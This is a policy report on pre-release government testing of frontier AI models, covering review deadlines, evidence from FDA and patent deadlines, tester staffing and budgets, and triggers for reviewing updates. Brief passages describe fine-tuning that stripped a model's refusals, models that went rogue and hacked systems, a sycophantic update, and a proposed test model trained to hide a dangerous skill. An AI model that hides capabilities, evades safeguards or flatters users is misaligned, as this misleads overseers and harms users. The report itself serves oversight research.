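A pause for missing information should end when the developer supplies it, even if no official has read it yet. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers, and OpenAI sent its experts to Washington. Both arrangements would help with questions that take an hour to answer in person but three days by letter.

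### Partners, employees and the public

The GPT-5.6 preview was useful to OpenAI partly because OpenAI could see whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. If the law had treated any outside use as release, OpenAI could not have run the preview until the tests were finished. But if previews never counted as release, a developer could easily avoid the rule by calling its product a preview and offering it to a million people. The law would have to limit the number of preview users, require checks on who they are, and ban developers from giving them the weights.

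Use inside the company is hard to exclude. The June 12 order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so their access mattered for export control even though they were not customers. Axios reported that the August framework would limit employees' access during the 30-day review and require detailed logs of who used the model. If these requirements cover the developer's own engineers, they could slow the people who have to fix the safeguards.

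Some limits on internal use during the review could improve safety, since a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. The Center for American Progress mentions several recently disclosed incidents in which models went rogue and hacked other systems. But a complete ban on internal use would prevent testing, because the developer has to run the model to find its faults. A law could instead allow testing and repairs on isolated computers during the review, and treat wider internal use, such as letting the model write the company's code, like a limited preview.

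### Clock terms for a statute

A law with a 30-day maximum review window would need at least these terms. The numbers are illustrative, and for most of them the exact value matters less than specifying one in the law.

- **Start.** Day 1 is the day the developer delivers the five items and the trial run succeeds. CAISI has three working days to name anything missing.
- **Release.** The developer may not offer the model to the public or publish its weights during the window. It may give access to a fixed number of vetted users after notifying CAISI.
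- **Pause.** The clock stops only while the developer owes information or has caused an access failure. Both sides can see the running count.
- **Fix.** A change to the safeguards leaves at least seven days for new tests, with a limit of 15 extra days in total.
- **Restart.** Retraining, or a switch to open weights, begins a new window. An agreement to resubmit an unchanged model does not.
- **Extension.** An official outside the testing team may add up to 15 days once, for written reasons given before day 30.
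- **Later restriction.** An agency that stops a release after the window closes must name its legal power, its evidence and the date on which the restriction will end.

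## Evidence on whether deadlines make reviews worse

In several studies, drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards, though FDA officials dispute the finding. Researchers have also found rushed drug approvals in December, and that patent examiners who get less time grant weaker patents. None of this research concerns AI, and most of it cannot show why the decisions were worse.

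### The FDA's bargain with drug companies

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Automatic approval under the 1938 drug law had ended in 1962, and the agency lost nothing by being late. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA promises to finish most reviews by a set date.

The FDA now aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority drugs treat serious conditions or improve significantly on existing treatments. Both periods start 60 days after the company applies, so the targets are about twelve months from application for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs.

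The deadline requires the FDA to decide on an application, but not to approve it. The agency can meet its goal by rejecting the application, and if it misses the deadline, the application is still not approved automatically.

No law requires the FDA to meet these goals, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008. But the agency rarely misses them, and doing so could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. It met all ten of its review goals for fiscal 2024. Its proposal for 2028 to 2032 keeps the same deadlines for new drugs (Eglovitch 2026, *PDUFA VIII*).

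### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first prominent test in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group, but with so few withdrawals the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

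FDA officials challenged the result in the same journal, and the authors corrected their data. The FDA also published its own list of deadline approvals, which shows how hard it is to classify the drugs. Duract, a painkiller withdrawn in 1998, went through three rounds of review over 27.7 months, and each round can have its own deadline. Because so few drugs are withdrawn, reclassifying two or three of them can change the odds of withdrawal a great deal.

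Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more years of data. They first examined the timing of approvals for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs still awaiting approval, the monthly approval rate was eight times as high in month six, when the deadline fell, as in month four. By month eight it had dropped almost twelvefold. For standard drugs, the surge came in month twelve until the deadline changed to ten months in 1997, and then it moved to month ten. Nothing about the drugs would explain that move, so the deadlines clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions.

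Whether the deadlines made decisions worse is harder to establish. Carpenter and colleagues took 337 drugs submitted after the Act and compared those approved within two months of the deadline with the rest, allowing for the disease, the year, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. A black-box warning is the most serious kind on an American drug label. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

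| Later problem | Odds for deadline approvals, compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The FDA and companies also issued more safety alerts about the deadline drugs. The result held when the researchers matched similar drugs, and when they compared the deadline approvals with drugs that had reached the same point in review before 1992. The last comparison shows that approvals at that stage had not always had so many safety problems, but it cannot rule out other changes after 1992 as the cause.

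Deadlines may cause harm in the last weeks of a review, when officials settle the label that tells doctors the dose and the dangers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time, and the inspectors described a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees on fewer drugs once it had deadlines. If rushed labels cause the harm, a late review might need only a few more days of careful work, and the drug itself might be worth approving.

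### The FDA's objections and later studies

In *Time Enough for Safety*, three FDA officials (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) answered this paper too. They said that it left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear data errors. After correcting the data and adding other factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems.

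A larger FDA team then looked for anything in a drug's application that could predict safety problems after approval. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that most easily measured features could not. These included how close to its goal date the FDA had approved the drug, according to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*. But of the roughly 200 drugs studied, companies withdrew only 11 for safety reasons, and 30 received new boxed warnings. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

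Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, avoided this problem by also counting events less serious than withdrawals. Among 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, they found 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of events of other drugs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 3.1. This is the best evidence from outside the original dispute for a link between deadlines and safety problems, but three withdrawals are too few to show much about the most serious outcome.

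The same study found that drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, which counts against the view that more time always makes a review safer. Downing and colleagues suggested that some of these drugs came with clearer evidence, KQED reported. A later analysis of 260 drugs, described by AJMC, similarly found that drugs that had spent more than 400 days in review tended to need a safety action sooner after approval. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so the length of a review reflects the drug as well as the reviewers.

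Comparisons of whole periods are less useful because they can't separate the effect of deadlines from that of the money and staff the 1992 Act also brought in. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* found 26.7 new black-box warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the Act, compared with 21.2 before it. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, which covered drugs submitted between 1981 and 2006, found no significant difference in warnings between periods.

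### The December rush

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for rushed drug approvals before dates that were not legal deadlines. Their data covered several thousand approvals between 1980 and 2016. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those in the EU, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals rose before the Lunar New Year.

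An annual quota doesn't explain the December rise in approvals, since the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break. They found that drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same diseases in the same years. The European estimate was statistically stronger than the American one, which was only borderline significant. Drugs that more people take get more reports, but the American pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for how widely each drug was used.

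They also checked whether officials left the hardest drugs until the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review. Companies also did not appear to time their applications to get a lenient review. American drugs whose normal review period would have ended in December had no more adverse effects than the rest.

That last test supports the researchers less than it seems to. If the rush itself does harm, drugs due in December should show at least a weaker effect, because the FDA presumably approves many of them on time. The effect may have been too weak to detect, or something else may distinguish the drugs the FDA actually approves in December.

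### Less time for each patent

Patent examiners work to time allowances instead of a single deadline, which makes them easier to study. The US Patent and Trademark Office gives an examiner a set number of hours per application and cuts the allowance at each promotion. A senior examiner gets roughly half as much time as a junior one for the same kind of application.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through promotions, which reduce the time they are given for each application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality.

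Comparing the same examiners before and after a promotion rules out the possibility that lenient people happen to have the busiest jobs. But besides having different hours, a promoted examiner has more experience and often more authority to decide alone, and either could lead to more grants. More experience would not readily explain why the extra patents were worse.

Patent law also makes granting an application easier than rejecting it. To reject one, an examiner has to find earlier inventions and explain why they rule out a patent. An examiner who runs out of time to search may have no grounds for refusal, so less searching leads to more approvals even if nobody wants them.

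### Hurry, hard cases and pressure to approve

Poor results near a deadline could have three causes. Reviewers might rush and miss things. The cases decided then might differ from the rest. Or reviewers might examine a case as carefully as usual but feel pressure to approve it.

Differences between cases can make deadlines look more or less harmful than they are. If easy drugs get through early, the ones left at the deadline are riskier, and the deadline will look harmful even when reviewers take their usual care. If officials instead hold easy cases and approve them just before the deadline to improve their figures, those approvals will look safe and hide the harm that rushing does in other cases.

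There are good reasons to suspect that agencies face pressure to approve. Cohen and colleagues point out that people can count an agency's approvals but can't see the injuries its refusals prevented. A refusal also brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, while the harm from a bad approval comes much later. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

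The drug studies cannot settle which cause matters most because they include only approved drugs. Researchers would need the refusals too, and they would need someone to assign the time limits at random. Each cause would then leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Wrong approvals under a shorter limit | Wrong refusals under a shorter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried work | More | More |
| Different cases | No change | No change |
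| Pressure to approve | More | No change or fewer |

If time limits were assigned at random, reviewers with short and long limits would get the same mix of cases, so any difference in errors would come from the limit. Hurried patent examiners can become more likely to approve applications even when nobody is pressing them to, so the researchers would also have to record how much work each reviewer did. A reviewer who ran every check and still approved a doubtful case was probably responding to pressure.

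None of these studies assigned time limits at random. Frakes and Wasserman come closest, and hurried work best explains their results. There is strong evidence that deadlines change when drug reviewers decide, but the evidence that deadlines make their decisions worse is suggestive and disputed.

### The benefits of faster decisions

Deadlines can do good even if they cause some bad approvals, because patients also suffer while they wait for a useful drug. KFF Health News reported that the average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees account for part of that drop. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the extra staff would probably have made it faster even without a deadline.

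In a 2008 study in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 Act saved well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of no more than about 56,000. The comparison covers the whole Act, so it does not show how much of the gain would have come from the added funding alone. It also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

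Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated that the December rush led to about 18,500 extra reports of adverse effects a year in the United States and the EU. If 7.6% of these involved a death, as in the American data, the rush would lead to about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions gave figures of up to 9,000. These estimates are uncertain because a report that a patient died does not prove that the drug was responsible. The researchers also could not measure the benefits to other patients, and they accept that if regulators are normally too cautious, some laxity might do more good than harm.

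Even then, it would make little sense for an agency to be lax only in December. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting how many drugs an agency may approve in one month, or holding December approvals for a second review in January. An AI agency could similarly stagger its deadlines if several developers wanted to release models in the same week.

Some of the people whom faster drug approval was meant to help came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who had campaigned for speed and later said that it had helped to "unleash drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market".

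### How much of this applies to AI testing

Drug reviewers usually have many months, so their experience is weak evidence about a 30-day window. The nearest comparison is an FDA pilot that gave selected companies vouchers for reviews lasting one to two months. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The reviews also involved more work than the stated timeline suggests, because companies could submit parts of an application early and had more contact with officials than usual.

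McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by May 2026 and none in the following months. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the pilot, though the health department says it continues. The pilot is too small and too recent to show whether such short reviews are safe.

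A shorter review would also affect AI testers differently from FDA reviewers. An FDA reviewer with less time reads the same company trials less carefully, while CAISI, which runs many of its own tests, would have less evidence to review. Its testers resemble patent examiners, who have to search for a reason to refuse. A short search that finds nothing can be mistaken for proof of safety. The patent study is therefore a better warning for AI testing than its subject suggests, particularly under a law that allows a model's release unless the testers object.

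If the law gave an agency a veto, the agency would face the same temptation to approve as the FDA. Without a veto, as under OpenAI's blueprint, officials might still feel pressure to write a reassuring report.

Repeating the drug studies on frontier models would take a long time. Suppose one release in ten normally leads to a serious problem, and a deadline doubles that to one in five. Researchers would need about 200 reviews with the deadline and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. An agency that reviewed 20 models a year would take 20 years to complete those 400 reviews, and by then both the models and the tests would have changed greatly. Researchers also could not find a close match for each model, as Carpenter and colleagues tried to do for drugs, because the few frontier models released in any given year differ in their abilities,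 their safeguards and how people access them.

Testers can retest an identical copy of an AI model, which the FDA cannot easily do with a drug. CAISI could write down its conclusions on day 30, keep testing until day 60 and then compare them with what it knew by then. For Heron, the imaginary model, this would have shown that a 30-day review missed the biology finding of day 44. A dozen such comparisons would give a rough idea of how often a 30-day limit changes the result, without waiting for anyone to come to harm.

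CAISI could separate the effects of hurry from those of pressure by giving several teams the same models and randomly assigning each team 15, 30 or 60 days. It would need to know in advance whether some of the models were dangerous. For example, it could include one trained to hide a dangerous skill and a harmless one that sounds alarming. CAISI could then count missed dangers and false alarms. Teams that knew they were in an experiment would probably take more care than usual, so the results might understate how much real deadlines harm reviews.

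## How many evaluators a deadline requires

Whether an agency can meet a 30-day deadline depends on how many models arrive while its teams are busy. An agency with enough staff for an average month will fall behind in a month when more models arrive than usual, and a model that arrives then may reach its deadline before anyone has tested it.

### A worked example

Suppose an American law requires CAISI to test every new frontier model within 30 days. Five developers each submit a model every 49 days, and each test occupies one team for the full 30 days.

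These numbers are illustrative, except for the 49 days. R&D World (2026) reports that, by one tracker's count, the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. That figure covers only one lab, and the example treats the median as an average. If a few gaps were very long, the average would be higher and the testers would have less to do.

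At this rate CAISI would receive about 37 models a year. The average load is the number of developers times the length of a test, divided by the gap between releases:

5 × 30 ÷ 49 = 3.06 teams

Four teams can be too few because developers choose their own submission dates. If submissions arrive at random, five or six models will sometimes need testing at once. The review window is exactly as long as the test, so if a model waits even a day for a team, its test cannot finish on time. Four teams would be enough if developers took turns and submitted one model every 9.8 days, because a team would always be free when the next model arrived.

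The Erlang loss formula gives the share of models that arrive when every team is busy. The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang devised it to work out how many lines a telephone exchange needed. If *a* is the load and *n* the number of teams, the share is:

B = (aⁿ ÷ n!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!)

Each term in the long sum is proportional to the chance that a particular number of teams are busy, starting with none. For four teams, the terms are 1, 3.06, 4.69, 4.78 and 3.66, which add up to 17.19. The last term corresponds to all four teams being busy, so the share of models without a team is 3.66 ÷ 17.19, or 21%.

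| Teams | Models that find no free team | Number a year, out of 37 | Time an average team spends testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 13 | 66% |
| 4 | 21% | 8 | 60% |
| 5 | 12% | 4 | 54% |
| 6 | 6% | 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 1% | Fewer than 1 | 38% |

Six teams would spend more than half their time with no pre-release model to test. They could use that time to build new tests or re-examine models already on sale, but a budget committee might still consider them idle.

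With five developers, the formula somewhat overstates the share of models that would be missed, because it allows one developer to submit two models close together. If no developer ever had more than one model in testing, five teams would always be enough. But releases may be more frequent than in the example. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, counted 23 flagship releases from seven labs in the first half of 2026, an average of eight days apart. At that rate, four teams would miss 29% of models and six would miss 10%. Two of the seven labs are Chinese, however, and might never submit a model to an American agency.

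### When a longer window helps

If the window is extended to 45 days but a test still takes 30, a model can wait up to 15 days for a team and still be finished on time. By a rough calculation, four teams would then miss the deadline for about 10% of models instead of 21%, because they could use quiet periods to catch up on work from busy ones.

Longer review windows do not let a team complete more tests in a year. A team working without pause could complete about 12, so three teams could complete 36.5, but the five developers would submit 37.2 models. Three teams would therefore miss some models however long the window was.

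The benefit also disappears if the testers spend the extra time on each model. If the window and the test both grew to 60 days, the load would double to 6.1 teams. The tests would be more thorough, but four teams would leave 48% of models untested.

### Crowded weeks and slow tests

Model releases bunch together. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, published articles on new models from Meta on the 8th, Anthropic on the 17th, Moonshot on the 20th, OpenAI on the 23rd and DeepSeek on the 24th. If each model had started a 30-day test that day, all five would have been in testing for the two weeks after the 24th, and four teams could not have covered them.

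The formula treats submissions as independent, but a developer may rush out a model because a competitor has just released one. If the law allowed release when time ran out, a developer with a doubtful model would also have a reason to submit it when the testers were busiest, because this could improve its chances of avoiding a full test.

Tests of the models that are hardest to assess are the most likely to run out of time. Suppose four models in five need 20 days of testing and the fifth needs 70 because its early answers are worrying. The average is 30 days. If every test stops on day 30, CAISI could report an annual completion rate of 80% without ever finishing a test on a worrying model.

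Difficult tests are slow partly because people have to interpret the results. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that evaluators must try different software setups to get a model's best performance. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. A model that partly succeeds at a dangerous task needs more of this work than one that plainly fails.

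Teams are not interchangeable either. If CAISI had only one biology group and each model needed ten days of its time, five developers would create slightly more work than the group could keep up with. Heron's biology tests could then run late even while cyber specialists were idle.

### What CAISI and the British institute have

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

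The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate), more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. ABC News puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. Most of the difference comes from whether the loan is counted.

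The gap is likely to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package of AI measures. It includes another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, for example, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the institute roughly 100 employees, which would put CAISI at about 30, or somewhat more if the British total includes many non-technical staff. CAISI has since lost people and has no permanent leader. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave for the White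 House, which would be a tenth of a staff of about 30.

NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or a little over 20 a year since CAISI's first agreements with developers, compared with 37 a year in the example. The comparison is loose because some of those evaluations may have taken a few days and others several months.

Britain's larger staff may already be finding more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several found by the British institute and none by CAISI. But CAISI may have reported its findings privately, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

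CAISI could borrow specialists from other agencies, though some of those agencies are short-staffed too. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps run the classified testing under President Trump's order, and the Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third.

### The price of six teams

If each team in the example has eight people, four teams would cost about $15 million a year and six about $22 million. These rough figures use the Institute for Progress's estimate of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, plus its allowances for contractors, computing and other expenses. The extra $7 million would pay for about six more finished tests a year, at roughly $1.2 million each.

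Four teams would therefore use up CAISI's working budget, leaving nothing for managers, standards work or the people who design the tests. The Institute for Progress estimates that the whole centre would cost $26 million in a basic version and $84 million in one that could do everything the administration has asked of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a wider range of costs for an enlarged centre with its own secure computing facilities.

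| Funding or estimate | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| The same, with the loan | About $15 million |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Draft of the Great American AI Act | $100 million |
| Institute for Progress, basic centre | $26 million |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped centre | $84 million |
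| Federation of American Scientists, enlarged centre | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would make CAISI permanent. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Transformer, a House rule stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, and that ceiling was then $20 million. The bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to provide it each year.

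The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment as well, saying nobody yet knew the right number. If the limit stays, CAISI might not be able to staff a sixth team even with a larger budget.

The Institute for Progress's estimate may be too low because it assumes that a set of tests will last for many years once built, and that the engineers who built it can then move on to running the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI evaluations meant to stay difficult for years become too easy within months. CAISI might therefore have to keep rebuilding its tests with the staff it had planned to move.

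Its allowance for computing is also small, at 8% of staff and overhead costs. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the British institute's warning in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Testers who give a model too little computing power may underestimate its hacking ability, so an agency could meet its deadline with cheap tests and still get the wrong answer.

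### Khan's objection and OpenAI's condition

In June 2026 Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examined OpenAI's blueprint line by line. Her main objection to its deadline is that developers could release a model untested because CAISI was too busy, so the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". In the four-team example, this would happen to about eight models a year, all submitted while every team was occupied.

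Khan sees two ways to fix this. Congress could fund CAISI well enough to keep up with every release, or it could replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She does not say how long the extension should be. A 15-day extension would roughly halve the number of models that four teams miss, as long as each test still took 30 days. If testers came to use all 45 days on every model, there would be enough work for 4.6 teams, and four could never keep up. A law could discourage this by extending the deadline only by the number of days a model had waited for a team.

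An extension helps with a busy month but not with a permanent shortage of staff. With three teams, CAISI would need extensions constantly and would still leave some tests unfinished.

In the blueprint, OpenAI had tried to deal with the shortage by proposing to delay the duty to test until CAISI had enough capacity. Congress would add responsibilities gradually, along with the people and money for them. The company has also lobbied for a stronger CAISI. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for CAISI to provide lasting federal capacity to evaluate advanced models.

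OpenAI would also limit the duty to the most capable systems. If only three in five of the models in the example qualified, the workload would fall to 1.8 teams' worth, and four teams would miss about 8% of deadlines.

This largely answers Khan's objection for the day the duty begins, but the blueprint has no similar check for later years. Suppose CAISI started with six teams and missed 6% of models. If the gap between each developer's releases then fell from 49 days to 25, the six teams would miss 26%. The gap shrank by more than that between 2023 and 2026. Congress could also cut CAISI's budget, or the developers could hire away its staff.

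Each year, CAISI could publish its average load, its number of teams and the share of tests it failed to finish. A poor result could trigger more funding or longer extensions. This yearly check would be safer than suspending the testing duty whenever capacity fell short, which would let opponents end testing by underfunding CAISI.

### Fees, bookings and outside testers

Developers could pay for the testers, as drug companies have helped pay for FDA reviewers since 1992. Six teams at $22 million a year would cost about $590,000 per model in the example. Fee income would double if releases doubled, whereas an appropriation would stay the same until Congress changed it.

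The money would arrive only when a developer submitted its model, though, and CAISI could not recruit and clear a biologist in 30 days. An annual charge on each developer, about $4.4 million in the example, would let CAISI hire in advance. The charge would be a heavier burden on a small company with its first frontier model, and Khan warns that testing requirements could act as a tollbooth for such companies. Congress could exempt developers below a certain revenue and fund their share itself.

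Fees alone would not solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies. He wants them to serve short tours of duty. Khan accepts that testers will often have to come from the developers, but wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

Scheduling tests in advance would cost much less than hiring more staff. If developers reserved their starting dates some weeks ahead and CAISI spaced them out, four teams could finish every test in the example on time, whereas with random arrivals even six would miss some deadlines. A developer might have to start a week earlier or later than it wanted, and CAISI would need to keep each developer's dates secret from its competitors.

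Outside testers could cover the weeks when bookings failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and units of MITRE and Carnegie Mellon. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they do not depend on the developers' money. But according to the paper, putting another organisation between the developer and the government adds time and cost. That would matter less if the centres had trained on CAISI's tests beforehand and had other work when CAISI did not need them.

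Private firms are harder to justify as a substitute for government testers. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors, but Khan points out that certifying outside assessors suits a government with too many cases to handle, and there are only about five frontier developers. She thinks government testers could be ready sooner and would be more independent than auditors paid by the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests avoiding such payments by having a separate body accredit and fund evaluators.

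Companies can also help without evaluating models themselves. In October 2026, Scale AI partnered with CAISI to publish DualChem, a test of the chemistry risks that models pose (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). If outsiders build more of the tests, CAISI can assign more of its own staff to running them. It would still have to check that a company had not designed a test so that its own customers' models would pass.

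### Choosing which tests to finish

When there are too few teams, someone has to decide which models wait. Testing models in order of arrival is simple, but it can leave a dangerous model untested while a team spends 30 days on a harmless one. CAISI could instead start with the models that could do the most damage if their tests weren't finished. An open-weight model would normally go ahead of a hosted one, since nobody can recall published weights.

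Testing the riskiest models first does not increase the number of finished tests, and it requires guessing each model's risk before anyone has tested it properly. The classified cyber test in the president's order could serve as a first screen, but it could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at biology, so CAISI would need a short test in each field.

A law could also name a minimum set of questions that CAISI must answer about every model. The Institute for Progress expects even a basic CAISI to test whether new models can help with weapons or pose cyber risks. For a frontier model, the minimum questions could be whether it gives serious help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and whether the safeguards it launches with prevent that help.

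The statute should name the questions that testing must answer and let CAISI choose the tests. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. CAISI should start with the slowest tests. If the specialists began Heron's biology tests on day 1 and left the quicker cyber tests for later, they would have the best chance of finishing both by day 30.

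## Faster review for small model updates

Developers retrain models already on sale, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards, sometimes every few weeks. If each change needed a full 30-day review, a developer that updated its model every two weeks would have two more versions ready before CAISI finished testing the first.

CAISI could hardly staff such reviews. In the earlier example, new models from five developers kept an average of 3.06 teams busy. If each developer also submitted an update every 14 days, and each update took 30 days to test, the updates alone would need 5 × 30 ÷ 14 = 10.7 teams. A five-day check would cut that to 1.8 teams.

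Full reviews could also make updates less safe. A developer might save up a dozen small changes and submit them together, which would make it harder to find the one that caused a problem. OpenAI wants testing rules to protect "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases successive versions and learns from how people use each one.

An expedited track would give small updates a shorter or lighter review. Officials grant early termination for mergers case by case, but developers planning frequent updates would need to know the conditions in advance. A law would have to settle four points:

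1. Which approved version CAISI compares the update with.
2. How large a change may be, and how to measure it.
3. Whether the developer or CAISI decides that an update qualifies.
4. What sends an update back to full review.

### Four possible triggers for a full review

Added training compute, the amount of calculation used in further training, is the easiest trigger to measure. A law could require a full review once further training exceeded, say, 1% of the original compute. But very little training can undo a model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it began to comply with harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. A 1% threshold would have missed both changes. It might also trigger a largely unnecessary review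 after a long training run to improve a model's Finnish.

A compute limit would also miss a developer that let its model work longer on each question, which can improve the answers without further training.

Benchmark gains are closer to what the testers care about, but a small gain on a short task can mean a large gain on a long one. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model's chance of completing each step is independent of the others. Raising that chance from 98% to 99% nearly triples the chance that the whole attack succeeds, from 13% to 37%.

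Some benchmarks can no longer show a gain, such as the simulated network attacks on which GPT-6 Astra already had a perfect average. Benchmarks can also miss changes in behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become excessively flattering, although its standard pre-release tests had looked good.

New tools and access can change what a model can do even if its weights stay the same. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known software flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, and 7% without it. An update that let such a model look up those descriptions could therefore help it exploit many more flaws, even if it could only read web pages. A tool that lets a model act online adds further risks. If Heron could already write a convincing fraudulent email, access to an email account would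 let it send thousands and answer the replies.

Most new tools are less worrying, and a developer should not have to wait 30 days to add a calendar or a calculator. CAISI could publish a list of tools that always need testing, such as those that run code, send messages, spend money or search for software flaws. It would have to update the list often, because a harmless-looking tool may let a model reach a dangerous one.

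The law needs a separate review trigger for weakened safeguards, because a developer can loosen them without changing the model. False alarms, like those from Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, give a company a commercial reason to relax a filter. If a filter that blocked 99% of attacks blocked 98% after an update, twice as many would get through. The law should base the trigger on the share of attacks that get through, because the share blocked would fall by only about 1%.

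A change to a model's written instructions can weaken safeguards too. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages after the company changed the software and instructions around it. xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause and that the faulty change had been live for 16 hours.

No single trigger would catch all these cases, so any one trigger should be enough to require a closer look. The closer look need not repeat every test. If only Heron's filter changed, testers would need to run only new attacks on the filter, as with a fix made during a review.

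### Thresholds in existing AI rules

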